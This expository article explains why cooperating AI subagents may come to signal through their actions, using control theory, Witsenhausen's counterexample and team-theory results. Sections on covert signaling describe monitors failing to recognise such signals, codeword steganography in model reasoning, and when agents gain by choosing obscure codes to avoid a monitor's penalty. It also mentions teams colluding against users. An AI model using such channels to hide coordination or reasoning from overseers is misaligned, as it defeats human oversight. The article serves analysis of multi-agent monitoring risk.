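# Why cooperating AI subagents may learn to signal covertly through their actions

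## What does it mean to signal through an action?

In control theory, signaling means choosing an action partly to convey information to another agent. Engineers also call it implicit communication. For example, a driver who edges forward at a junction both moves the car and shows other drivers an intention to go. Researchers trace the idea to 1968, when the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a problem involving two controllers. Others later interpreted it as a problem of communicating through the system being controlled.

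The idea bears on AI because developers now build pipelines in which one AI agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among other agents, its subagents. The subagents work toward one result but see different information. They send each other text, which a person or a program can read, but they also write files, call tools and leave results that other subagents can see. When one subagent knows something another needs and the text can't carry it, the best joint plan may be to convey it through actions. No agent has to want secrecy for this to happen. Signaling that merely goes unread therefore differs from signaling that an agent chooses because nobody will read it.

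### Teams, and who knows what

Suppose an orchestrator has to forecast next month's sales for a chain of shops. It sends the raw records to subagent A to clean, and subagent B builds the forecast from the cleaned file. A also writes B a handoff note with fixed fields for rows read, rows dropped and columns kept. While cleaning, A notices that one shop's figures look invented, but the note has no field for reporting this.

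In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) distinguishes teams from games by whether the decision makers share one objective or each have their own. A and B are a team if both care only about the accuracy of the forecast minus the computing bill. The theory assumes a fully shared objective, and whether real subagents have one is an empirical question.

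A's observations about the shop are private information because A knows them and B does not. *GenCoord* (2026), which deals with pairs of cooperating language-model agents, uses a narrower definition: information is private only if the partner cannot observe it and needs to know its consequences to choose compatible work. A knows thousands of facts about the raw records that would never change B's forecast, and a sensible team would not bother to pass them along.

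Common information is what every agent in the team knows, and knows that the others know, such as an instruction the orchestrator sent to both subagents. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does. In the notation of *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012), agent i holds information Iᵢ and follows policy γᵢ, so it takes the action uᵢ = γᵢ(Iᵢ). The team chooses the policies γ₁, …, γₙ together to minimize the expected loss E[ℓ(ω, u₁, …, uₙ)], where ω stands for everything uncertain in the world.

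*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows that a broad class of team problems is equivalent to the problem of one imaginary coordinator who sees only the information all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on its local information. It doesn't learn that the shop's figures look invented, but it can decide in advance what A will do if they do, and what B should conclude from seeing A do it. Because these rules are chosen together, they can form a code in which A turns private information into an action and B reads it back.

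The information structure specifies "who knows what about the system and when", in Mahajan and Mannan's phrase, and whose actions affect what others observe. A's cleaning changes the file that B sees. If B also had everything A knew, the structure would be partially nested. The structure is nonclassical because B has only the file and the note, so A's action affects what B observes but B does not know what A knew. Mahajan and colleagues define signaling as "the policy of communication through control actions" and identify it as the reason many nonclassical problems are hard. At the other extreme, all agents receive the same information and forget none of it. The encyclopedia entry *Information Structures, the Witsenhausen Counterexample, and Communicating Using Actions* points out that adding a communication link to such a team does not improve the best performance it can achieve, because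 the agents have no new information to share.

An explicit channel is a route that someone has provided for messages, here the handoff note. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, use the term only for a system dedicated solely to communication. They define an implicit channel as one that has some other primary purpose but also carries decodable information. The cleaned file fits that definition. A can put the file's columns in any order without hurting the forecast. This freedom to vary an action with little or no loss of performance is called slack. If A's rule is to put the doubtful shop last, and B's rule is to discount whatever comes last, the column order carries a message.

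A signals through an action when it would act differently if B could not see the result. If A would have deleted the suspicious rows with nobody looking, the deletion is not a signal, even if B guesses the reason from the gap. A need not deliberate to signal, because a training process that keeps whichever policies score best can leave it with the habit. Agents have to learn which features of their surroundings a partner left as signals and which came from ordinary work. The difference is hard to see, and the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this ambiguity among the main drawbacks of implicit communication.

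### A one-bit example

We can simplify the pipeline to a model with one random bit, X, which is 1 if the shop's figures are bad and 0 if they are sound, each with probability 1/2. A sees X, then either does nothing more or runs a second pass over the file. The second pass changes no data, but B can tell from a timestamp whether it ran. B sees nothing else and guesses X. The team scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus c if A ran the second pass.

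A has four possible fixed policies: never run the pass, always run it, run it only when X = 1, or run it only when X = 0. B also has four, since it can guess 0 or 1 after seeing the pass and 0 or 1 after not seeing it. The sixteen combinations produce only a few distinct values.

| When A runs the second pass | How B guesses | Expected team payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Any rule | 1/2 |
| Always | Any rule | 1/2 − c |
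| Only when X = 1 | 1 if the pass ran, otherwise 0 | 1 − c/2 |
| Only when X = 1 | The same guess every time | 1/2 − c/2 |
| Only when X = 1 | 0 if the pass ran, otherwise 1 | −c/2 |

Running the pass only when X = 0 gives the last three values again, with B's two matching rules swapped. Randomizing gives an average of the table's entries, so it cannot beat the best one. Without signaling, the team's expected reward is 1/2. With signaling, it is 1 − c/2, because B is always right and A loses c half the time. Signaling gives a higher expected reward whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.2, for example, the team's expected reward is 0.9 instead of 0.5.

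If B misreads the timestamp with probability e, where e is below 1/2, it guesses right with probability 1 − e, and the team's expected reward is 1 − e − c/2. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when c < 1 − 2e. If B misreads one timestamp in ten, signaling helps only when c is below 0.8. If B misreads four in ten, the limit falls to 0.2, and it approaches 0 as e approaches 1/2.

The second pass does not improve the forecast. Someone who examined A alone and scored each action by its direct effect would conclude that A wastes c half the time. They would see the gain from the second pass only if they also considered B's rule.

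*The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) studies a continuous version of the same trade-off. Two controllers with no explicit channel steer a system toward a target that only one of them, the leader, knows. The leader adds a deliberate deviation to its control input. The follower knows what the input would have been without the deviation, so it subtracts that and uses the remainder to refine its estimate of the target. For control alone, the deviation is a disturbance, but in simulations the pair still performed nearly as well as it would have with explicit communication.

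The one-bit example has two equally good codes, which matters later. "Pass means bad" and "pass means sound" both earn 1 − c/2, but if A uses one and B the other, the team gets −c/2, which is worse than silence. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a related game that makes the choice of code harder, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gave that game to language-model agents. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off with no effect on the payoff, remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which subtracts 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. The team gains 10 if Bob guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gets 0.5 if he declines to guess. Using the light earns 10 if Alice and Bob share a code. If they don't, guessing from the light averages 0, so Alice does better to remove the wall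 for a sure 5. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used light on to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog.

Hu and colleagues use the term "grounded information" for what Bob learns from the open wall, because it is true regardless of what he believes about Alice's habits. In the card game Hanabi, where players hint at each other's cards, a hint that a card is green is grounded in the same way. The player receiving the hint can infer that the card is also safe to play only if the players have agreed to hint at no other kind of card. The second pass in the one-bit example has no grounded meaning, because its content comes entirely from the code.

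### Three senses of "covert"

A signals about the shop through its actions instead of the handoff note, so the signal is covert in the mild sense that it travels outside the explicit channel. A shared goal is enough to produce this when one agent has private information that matters and the note cannot carry it. The payoff, 1 − c/2, does not depend on what outsiders know, so A and B would do just as well if they printed their signaling code at the top of the log.

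"Covert" can also mean that the monitor, a person or program outside the team that inspects the agents' messages and actions, does not recognize the signal. In this sense, the same behavior by A and B can be covert to one monitor and not to another. A monitor that reads only the notes will miss the second pass. One that compares timestamps with the raw records will find, after a few dozen files, that the second pass runs exactly when the figures are bad.

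In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) measure hidden signalling by comparing how much a text helps a receiver who knows the code with how much it helps a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability who does not. In one test, they trained a model to keep track of a coin over a series of flips while reasoning in codewords, with Sun or East for heads and Moon or West for tails. With the same model as the receiver, the gap between receiver and sentinel was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1 when the sentinel had learned no codewords, and 0.29 when it had learned Sun and Moon.

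In the strongest sense of covert signaling, an agent chooses a signal in order to hide it. A shared task alone doesn't give agents a reason to do this. Suppose A and B can use a plain code that lowers the team's reward by c₁ or an obscure one that lowers it by a larger amount, c₂, and that a monitor recognizes the codes with probabilities d₁ and d₂. If recognition brings the team a penalty p, the obscure code gives the higher expected reward when (c₂ − c₁)/2 < p(d₁ − d₂). This can't happen when p is zero, so recognition must hurt the team somehow, for example because visible signaling is punished or because the monitor would stop the agents' plan. Anwar and colleagues similarly argue that agents use hidden messages in general for some further end. Their example is a language model that avoids a penalty for reasoning in a way its overseers have prohibited.

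The most efficient code may happen to be obscure, and a team with no interest in hiding will then adopt it. A monitor's failure to notice a signal is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to hide it. From here on, "covert" describes a signal that is sent outside the explicit channel and that the monitor doesn't recognize, whether or not the agents meant to hide it.

### Neighboring phenomena

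Of the better-known things that resemble signaling through actions, the closest is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on the outcome. *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) gives turn indicators and traffic lights as examples, since neither affects the driving directly. A driver who edges forward at a junction to show that they intend to go is signaling through an action, because the movement is itself part of the driving.

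Economists also use "signaling" for parties whose interests conflict, and *Teams, signaling, and information theory* (Ho, Kastner and Wong, 1978) set out to unify that work with team theory. When interests conflict, cost can make a signal credible. A job applicant's expensive credential persuades an employer because a weaker applicant would not find it worth the expense. In a team, B has no reason to doubt A, so the cost is pure loss and the ideal c is zero.

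Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking text. Anwar and colleagues cite a classical definition that requires that nobody be able to detect that a hidden message exists. Signaling through actions doesn't have to meet this requirement, and A's timestamps would clearly fail it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as usually being secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. It extends the term to AI agents whose interests already agree but whose cooperation is unwanted. A team can therefore collude, for instance against its own users, and signaling is one way it might do so. Signaling can also be harmless, as when an agent tells B about a bad shop.

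Subliminal learning passes traits from one model to another through training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate plain number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, provided that the two models had the same base model or behaviorally matched ones. The teacher does not choose its numbers to inform anyone, and the student changes because its weights are updated, not because it reads a code during a task. The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in open-weight models when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA), but not when they trained all the weights. They could not check the OpenAI models that had reliably shown the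 effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

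## What did Witsenhausen's counterexample show?

In the one-bit example, A's second pass was useful only for signaling, so the best plan used it that way. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 problem has no such spare action. Its first controller raises or lowers a number, is penalized for doing so, and can send information only through that same change. Witsenhausen used the problem to refute a conjecture about linear rules. The problem also showed that a team can gain a great deal by putting information into ordinary actions, even when nobody designed those actions to carry any.

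### The problem

The initial state X₀ is a random number with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees X₀ exactly and adds a correction U₁, which makes the state X₁ = X₀ + U₁. The correction costs k²U₁². The second controller sees only Y = X₁ + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. It subtracts an amount U₂ free of charge, and the team then pays the square of whatever remains. The two controllers choose their rules together to minimize

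J = k²E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²].

The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second acts without penalty on a noisy observation. Whatever rule the first follows, the second's best action is to subtract its best estimate of X₁ given Y. The second term of J is therefore the mean squared error of that estimate.

If the second controller also knew X₀, it could work out X₁ and cancel it exactly. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove that the team's cost would then be zero. The cost therefore comes entirely from the second controller not knowing X₀.

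### Why linear rules looked best

A linear rule multiplies what a controller sees by a constant. Such a rule is optimal when a single controller remembers everything it has seen, the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, say this is because sums of jointly Gaussian variables are Gaussian. A natural conjecture was that linear rules would also be optimal for several controllers with different information.

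Neither controller can improve on the best pair of linear rules by changing its own rule alone. If the first controller sets X₁ = tX₀, then X₁ and Y are jointly Gaussian, so the second controller's best estimate of X₁ is a multiple of Y. If the second controller subtracts bY, the first controller's best choice minimizes k²(X₁ − X₀)² + (1 − b)²X₁² + b². That choice is X₁ = k²X₀/(k² + (1 − b)²), which is also linear.

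The one-bit example has the same kind of trap, because A and B can only do better if both change together. If B ignores the timestamp, A has no reason to run the second pass, and if A never runs it, B has no reason to check the timestamp.

### The classic case

Most numerical work uses k = 0.2 and σ = 5, which *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) describes as the most studied case. These values are convenient because k²σ² = 1.

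Estimating a Gaussian variable of variance v through unit noise leaves a mean squared error of v/(v + 1). With the linear rule X₁ = tX₀, the total cost is therefore

J(t) = (1 − t)² + 25t²/(25t² + 1).

If the first controller cancels the state entirely, t is 0 and the cost is 1. If it does nothing, t is 1 and the cost is 25/26, or 0.9615. Zhu and Başar show that when kσ = 1 and k is below 1/2, the minimum is exactly 1 − k², which here is 0.96. Two values of t achieve it, 0.958 and 0.042. With the larger one, the first controller hardly acts and nearly all the cost is estimation error. With the smaller one, it pays 0.918 to push the state close to zero. Either way, the best linear pair saves only 0.16 percent compared with doing nothing. (Mehmetoglu and colleagues list the best linear cost as 0.961852. That figure can't be right, because doing nothing costs less.)

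Witsenhausen's alternative is to move the state to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The correction then has size |5 − |X₀||, and its mean square is

25 − 10·E|X₀| + 25 = 50 − 50√(2/π) ≈ 10.106,

because the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable is σ√(2/π). Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives a first-stage cost of 0.4042. The second controller knows that X₁ is either +5 or −5, so it only has to work out which. Noise of standard deviation 1 has to exceed 5 in the wrong direction to mislead it, which happens about three times in ten million. The estimation error adds about 0.00002, and the total is 0.4043.

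Under this rule X₁ takes two equally likely values, so it carries exactly one bit, the sign of X₀. The first controller makes the magnitude of X₀ irrelevant to the second, because X₁ is 5 whether X₀ was 2 or 9.

The rule also passes the earlier test for signaling. If the second controller saw nothing, the best plan would be to shrink every state to about 4 percent of its size. Instead, the first controller pushes the state away from zero whenever X₀ lies between −5 and 5, which happens about 68 percent of the time. If X₀ is 1, for example, it pushes the state up to 5 and incurs a penalty of 0.04 × 16 = 0.64, although the team's goal is for the state to end at zero. Like A's second pass, these pushes look wasteful to anyone who examines the first controller alone.

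### Why a lumpy distribution helps

Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, rewrote the problem in a form that makes the trade-off easier to see. Instead of choosing a rule, the team chooses the distribution Q that it wants X₁ to have. With P for the distribution of X₀, the lowest possible cost is

J* = min over Q of { k²W₂²(P, Q) + mmse(Q) }.

Here W₂²(P, Q), a quantity from optimal transport theory, is the smallest average squared distance the state has to move to turn P into Q. The second term, mmse(Q), is the smallest mean squared error achievable when estimating a draw from Q observed through unit noise.

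When P is Gaussian, a Gaussian Q has the smallest movement term of any distribution with the same variance, but also the largest estimation term. Linear rules always produce a Gaussian Q. Leaving the state alone and splitting it into spikes at +5 and −5 both give a variance of 25. Leaving it alone gives a movement term of 0 and an estimation term of 0.9615, while splitting it gives a movement term of 0.4042 and an estimation term of almost 0.

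The same form explains why the problem is hard to solve. Wu and Verdú point out that mmse(Q) is concave in Q, so the problem is not convex. A search that only moves downhill can therefore stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

### More levels, lower cost

Two levels closer to zero than ±5 can do better. Ignoring noise, the pair that takes the least effort to reach is ±σ√(2/π), or about ±3.99, since that is the average size of the state. Moving the levels inward saves effort but makes the sign slightly easier to misread. Zhu and Başar put the objective value of the best compromise at about 0.3648.

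Adding levels helps more, because with four the first controller moves each state a shorter distance and the levels are still far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish them. Later researchers also sloped the steps slightly, so that X₁ rises a little with X₀ within each step. Mehmetoglu and colleagues collected the earlier records and added their own.

| First controller's rule (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Total cost |
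|---|---|
| Cancel the state | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two levels, at ±5 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels, best placed | 0.3648 |
| Four levels | 0.190 |
| Five sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Seven sloped steps | 0.16708 |
| Eight sloped steps | 0.166923 |
| Ten sloped steps | 0.166923 (lower by 0.0000003) |
| Lowest published value found | 0.166897 |

The last figure is from Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019). His program represents both controllers' rules as values on a fine grid. It alternates between making small adjustments at each point and letting points copy a neighbor's value, so that they can jump from one level to another. Tseng describes his result as very close to the record for this problem, which he credits to a 2017 algorithm that his program generalizes.

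The best known rule therefore has about a sixth of the cost of the best linear one. Most of the reduction comes from the first few steps. Going from eight steps to ten lowers the cost by less than a millionth, because the extra steps matter only for extreme states that almost never occur.

### How large the gain can be, and how close to optimal

The ratio of the best linear rule's cost to a nonlinear rule's cost can be arbitrarily large. Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai proved this in 1999 by letting σ grow while keeping kσ = 1, so that k shrinks toward zero. The best linear cost, 1 − k², then approaches 1. Suppose instead that the first controller moves each state to the nearest of many levels spaced a distance d apart. The average squared move is about d²/12, so the first-stage cost is about k²d²/12. The second controller makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds d/2, which has probability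 below e^(−d²/8). If d² grows like 16 ln(1/k), the costs of both stages shrink toward zero as k does.

*The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) gives an example with k = 0.01 and σ = 500. The best linear rule has a cost of nearly 1. A rule that moves the state to the nearest of a set of levels about 9.92 apart has a cost of 0.00089, less than a thousandth as much. Roughly 300 of those levels lie within three standard deviations of zero, so the state carries far more than one bit.

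These comparisons show only that some nonlinear rules beat linear ones. Judging how good the nonlinear rules are requires a lower bound on what any rule could achieve, and Witsenhausen's own bound was too loose when k is small and σ is large. Grover and colleagues derived a better one from information theory. The second controller's estimate of X₁ is also an estimate of X₀, and the first controller can convey X₀ through noise only so accurately when it can make only limited corrections. They tightened this limit by accounting for the rare occasions when ordinary noise behaves like much stronger noise.

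They then compared the bound with the best of three simple plans: do nothing, cancel the state, or move it to evenly spaced levels. For every k and σ, the best of the three has a cost at most 100 times the optimum. A numerical calculation brings the factor below 8, and in the example above it is below 3. By contrast, a team limited to linear rules can do worse than the optimum by any factor.

For the classic case, a general factor of 8 is a weak guarantee, since by itself it would allow an optimum near 0.02. Several quite different search methods have all ended up near 0.167, which is better evidence that little remains to be gained. It isn't proof, particularly as discrete versions of the problem are known to be computationally hard.

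Some researchers doubted that the problem matters in practice. Michael Rotkowitz showed that linear rules are optimal again if a design is judged by its worst case relative to the size of the disturbances, instead of by its average performance. This led the control theorist John Doyle to ask whether the counterexample was relevant. Grover and colleagues reply that the worst-case standard requires engineers to guard against impossible events, such as the initial state and the noise being chosen together to defeat the controllers. They add that knowing a limit on the size of the noise is enough for multi-level rules to beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Their reply is persuasive where designers know roughly what conditions to expect. It also applies to any system that learns by maximizing its average score, because signaling helps under that standard.

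### Where linear rules stop being best

For decades nobody knew exactly which values of k and σ made linear rules optimal. Wu and Verdú had shown that nonlinear rules outperform linear ones for any k below 0.564 when σ is large enough, but this left most of the range open. Lu and Li settled the question for every positive k and σ in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (October 2026).

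Their threshold is

k_c(σ) = 0 if σ ≤ 1/2,
k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²) if σ > 1/2,

where q is the one number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. If k is at or above the threshold, the best pair of rules is linear and there is essentially only one such pair. If k is below it, every optimal rule for the first controller is nonlinear.

At σ = 5, the equation becomes q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 0.04, which gives q ≈ 0.0194. The threshold is then about 1.9806 × 0.9998, or 1.98. The same calculation for other values of σ gives the following.

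| σ | q | Threshold k_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | not needed | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.731 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.0194 | 1.98 |
| Very large | near 0 | approaches 2 |

The classic case has k = 0.2, about a tenth of the threshold, so it lies far inside the nonlinear region. The gap is even larger in terms of k², which is the penalty on a squared unit of correction relative to a squared unit of final error. At σ = 5, linear rules become optimal only when k² reaches about 3.9, and in the classic case it is 0.04.

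Half of the proof shows how a team can improve on a linear rule. In the classic case, where the linear rule is X₁ = 0.958X₀, the first controller can keep that rule for states below some very distant point T and move every state above T to the single point 1.1T. Gaussian tails fall off so fast that nearly all the states above T lie just above it, so the new correction is about 0.1T and its cost is about 0.01k²T². Under the linear rule, the cost for the same states is about 0.042k²T², counting both controllers. Observations near 1.1T are much rarer under the old rule than states above T, so when the second controller sees one, it can safely conclude that the first controller used the special point.

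Lu and Li show that a trick of this kind works whenever

√(α² + 1/σ²) < 1 + √(1 − α),

where α is the multiplier in the linear rule. The other half of the proof deals with the cases where the inequality fails. Using Wu and Verdú's form of the problem, they show that any non-Gaussian distribution for X₁ then costs more in movement than it saves in estimation error. The two halves meet exactly, and this fixes the boundary.

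In the linear region, the solution is explicit except for one number, α. The first controller sets X₁ = αX₀, and the second subtracts α²σ²/(1 + α²σ²) times its observation. The multiplier α is the unique solution between 0 and 1 of k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)², which a computer can find immediately.

Below the boundary, signaling may still make no practical difference, because a gain that depends on states beyond a distant T may be too small to notice. Lu and Li searched for better nonlinear rules at 106 points below the boundary and found one at only 39 of them. They found none at the 86 points above it. At k = 1 and σ = 1, well below the threshold of 1.57, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* reports computed rules almost identical to the best linear ones and attributes the small difference in cost to numerical error. In the classic case, by contrast, the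 nonlinear gain is large.

The first controller can take account of the second's observation on either side of the boundary. At k = 2 and σ = 5, just inside the linear region, the first controller leaves the state almost untouched, whereas it would shrink the state by a fifth if the second controller saw nothing.

### What it means that the optimal rule is not "tame"

Lu and Li also proved that, below the boundary, no optimal rule for the first controller has a tame description. "Tame" is a term from a branch of geometry that studies functions without endless wiggling. In a tame setting, any set of numbers you can define is a finite collection of points and intervals. Polynomials, square roots and finite patchworks of them are all tame. The sine function over the whole number line is not, because it crosses zero infinitely many times.

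The proof concerns the ratio X₁/X₀ as the initial state grows. If a tame rule keeps this ratio bounded, the ratio must eventually rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so it approaches a limit. Lu and Li show that under an optimal nonlinear rule, the ratio instead keeps moving between two different values, however large the state becomes. The optimal rule's departures from a straight line must therefore keep growing in proportion to the state, unlike those of a rule with evenly spaced levels, whose ratio approaches 1.

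Therefore, no tame formula with a fixed number of adjustable constants can be exactly optimal. This rules out every staircase with finitely many steps, whether sloped or flat, and every fixed-size neural network built from piecewise-linear units. Wu and Verdú had already ruled out the staircases with a different argument, showing that the optimal rule is strictly increasing and cannot consist of straight pieces.

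Simple rules can still perform well. Lu and Li state that they do not claim any performance gap between tame rules and the optimum. Wu and Verdú proved that piecewise constant rules with enough pieces can come arbitrarily close to the optimal cost. The endless wiggling concerns very large states, and at σ = 5 a state beyond ±30 occurs about twice in a billion draws. A team that learned a ten-step rule would get almost all of the benefit.

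### What remains open

Witsenhausen's problem is now partly solved, though many accounts still call it unsolved. At or above Lu and Li's threshold, an explicit optimal pair of rules and its exact cost are known. Below the threshold, which includes the classic case, an optimal rule exists and simple rules come within a constant factor of its cost, but nobody has found the optimal rule or its exact cost. Zhu and Başar wrote in November 2026 that no closed-form solution of the two-stage problem is known, and that remains true of the nonlinear region. Lu and Li conjecture that the lack of a tame description is a serious obstacle to finding such a solution.

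Researchers know less about longer chains, where a controller in the middle has to read one signal and send another with the same action. Zhu and Başar studied three controllers in a row, with the classic values of k and σ, unit noise at each observation, and linear rules for the first two. They found three competing plans: the first controller cancels nearly everything, the first two do almost nothing and leave the work to the last, or the first two share the work. Sharing has a cost of about 0.901, compared with about 0.958 for each of the other plans, but it is the best of the three only when the initial variance is between about 21.9 and 28.2. At either edge of that range, the best linear plan changes abruptly, so a small difference in variance can greatly change what each controller should do.

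## When does the best team policy signal, and when does it not?

In Witsenhausen's problem, the first controller signals because the second sees the result of the first's action but doesn't know the initial state, which the first does. If the second controller saw nothing, no message could reach it, and if it knew the initial state, it would need no message. Control theorists sort teams into three classes by whether one member's action affects what another sees and, if so, whether the other also knows what the first knew. For two of the classes, they have proved that, under standard assumptions, the best rules are linear and leave no reason to signal. In the third class, which includes Witsenhausen's problem, signaling helps in only some cases.

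### Static teams

In a static team, no agent's action affects what another agent observes. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner built the first theory of teams around this case. Suppose A and B each get a noisy reading of x, the amount by which next month's sales will depart from normal. Each adds a correction to the forecast, u_A or u_B, without seeing the other's reading or correction. The team's loss is

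(x − u_A − u_B)² + u_A² + u_B²,

which is the squared error left in the forecast plus a charge for large corrections. Let x and the noise in each reading be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1.

A's best estimate of x is half its reading. If B multiplies its own reading by some number a, A can work out B's expected correction and its own best reply. Each agent's rule is the best reply to the other's when both multiply by 1/5, which gives a loss of 0.6. The loss is slightly higher, 0.611, if each agent takes the correction it would make if both knew x, which is x/3, and substitutes its own estimate for x, giving a multiplier of 1/6. Gattami (2012) notes in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* that control theorists for a while believed this shortcut would work for teams.

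Radner's theorem guarantees that no other pair of rules, however complicated, beats 1/5. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, give a version of the theorem that later authors generalized. It assumes a static team whose loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in all the actions together, and technical conditions that keep the expected values finite. Under these assumptions, a joint policy is optimal if no agent can lower the expected loss by slightly changing its own actions. If the loss is strictly convex, that policy is the only optimal one. With Gaussian uncertainty, linear observations and a strictly convex quadratic loss, some set of linear rules always meets this condition, so the best rules are linear.

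The theorem relies on the convex loss to rule out the trap in the one-bit example, where A and B can improve only by changing together. Without a convex loss, two subagents that must choose the same file format can get stuck on the slower of two options, even though neither sees what the other does.

### Partially nested teams

Now suppose A acts first and B sees the forecast after A has corrected it. A's action affects what B observes, which makes the team dynamic. But if B also receives A's reading, it learns nothing new from A's action. The team chose its rules together, so B knows A's rule and can calculate A's correction without looking at the forecast. A's best rule is to multiply its reading by 1/6, whether or not B sees the corrected forecast. The loss falls to 0.583 because B has two readings to work from.

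Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved the general result in 1972. They assumed a partially nested team with Gaussian uncertainty, a quadratic loss, and observations that are linear in the random variables and in earlier actions. Any member whose observation depends on an earlier action can then calculate that action and subtract its effect. The remainder depends only on the random variables, so the team is equivalent to a static one with the same loss. Radner's theorem applies to the static team, so linear rules are optimal in the original team too.

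In the strictest case, which control theorists call classical, each agent knows everything earlier agents knew. Partial nesting is a weaker condition, under which B needs A's information only if A's action affects what B sees. *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (Malikopoulos, 2021) describes partial nesting more loosely, as a structure in which some members' information overlaps and they forget nothing. But overlap alone doesn't remove the reason to signal. In the sales pipeline, A and B both have the orchestrator's instruction, but B doesn't know what A saw in the raw records.

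### Nonclassical teams

If B sees the corrected forecast but not A's reading, the information structure is nonclassical, as it is in the one-bit example and Witsenhausen's problem. Başar points out in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* that a single agent faces the same problem if it acts twice and doesn't remember its first observation the second time. The agent can then use its first action to pass information about that observation to its later self.

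A nonclassical information structure makes signaling possible but not necessarily worthwhile. In an example from Yüksel and Saldi, two controllers each steer their own system, and their actions also affect a third system that both can observe. Either controller could use the third system to send messages, but the loss depends only on how well each controls its own system and how much effort it uses. Controller 1 also has a reading of controller 2's system, but this is just a noisier copy of a reading controller 2 already has. Neither controller knows anything the other could use, and the best rules are linear and send no messages.

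### Five conditions for a signaling incentive

*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, by Karlsson, Gattami and colleagues, calls an agent's reason to signal a "signaling incentive". Such an incentive requires five conditions. The table breaks them one at a time in the one-bit example, where A can run a second pass at cost c to tell B about a bad shop.

| Condition | Change that breaks it | Best payoff without the signal | Payoff with the signal |
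|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The sender has private information | B also sees whether the figures are bad | 1 | 1 − c/2 |
| 2. The receiver could use it | The shop is so small that the team scores 1 whatever B guesses | 1 | 1 − c/2 |
| 3. The receiver observes some effect of the sender's action | The system deletes the timestamp | 1/2 | 1/2 − c/2 |
| 4. The sender has slack | The second pass costs 1 or more | 1/2 | 1 − c/2, which is at most 1/2 |
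| 5. No explicit channel delivers the same information equally well for the same cost or less | The handoff note gains a field that costs m to fill in, with m no greater than c | 1 − m/2 | 1 − c/2 |

In every row, the team does at least as well without the signal. Static teams don't meet the third condition because no member sees the effect of another's action. Partially nested teams don't meet the first condition when one member sees the effect of another's action, because that member also has the information behind the action. Yüksel and Saldi's two controllers don't meet the second condition.

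Tasks leave A different amounts of slack in choosing its action. The less the information helps the team, the less the action can hurt the task for signaling to remain the best policy. If the task fixes A's action completely, for example because the orchestrator has ordered A to delete every suspicious row, A can't signal through that action at all.

The fifth condition depends on how much effort each route takes as well as how much information it can carry. A still does better to run a second pass if filling in a suitable field in the note takes more effort than the pass, or if the field is easy to fill in but something garbles it on the way. A team can also split its information between the note and the pass.

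The best team policy signals only if all five conditions hold, and even then it depends on the amounts involved. The harder results that follow show whether the list of conditions is complete.

### Linear rules can still signal

It is easy to read "linear rules are optimal" as "nobody signals". A problem that Başar discusses shows why this is wrong. A sender sees a Gaussian number x with standard deviation σ and chooses an action u₀. A receiver sees u₀ plus noise of standard deviation 1 and chooses u₁. The team's loss is

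k₀u₀² + (u₁ − x)²,

so the sender pays for large actions and the receiver has to guess x. The structure is nonclassical, with exactly the same flow of information as in Witsenhausen's problem. But the best rules here are linear.

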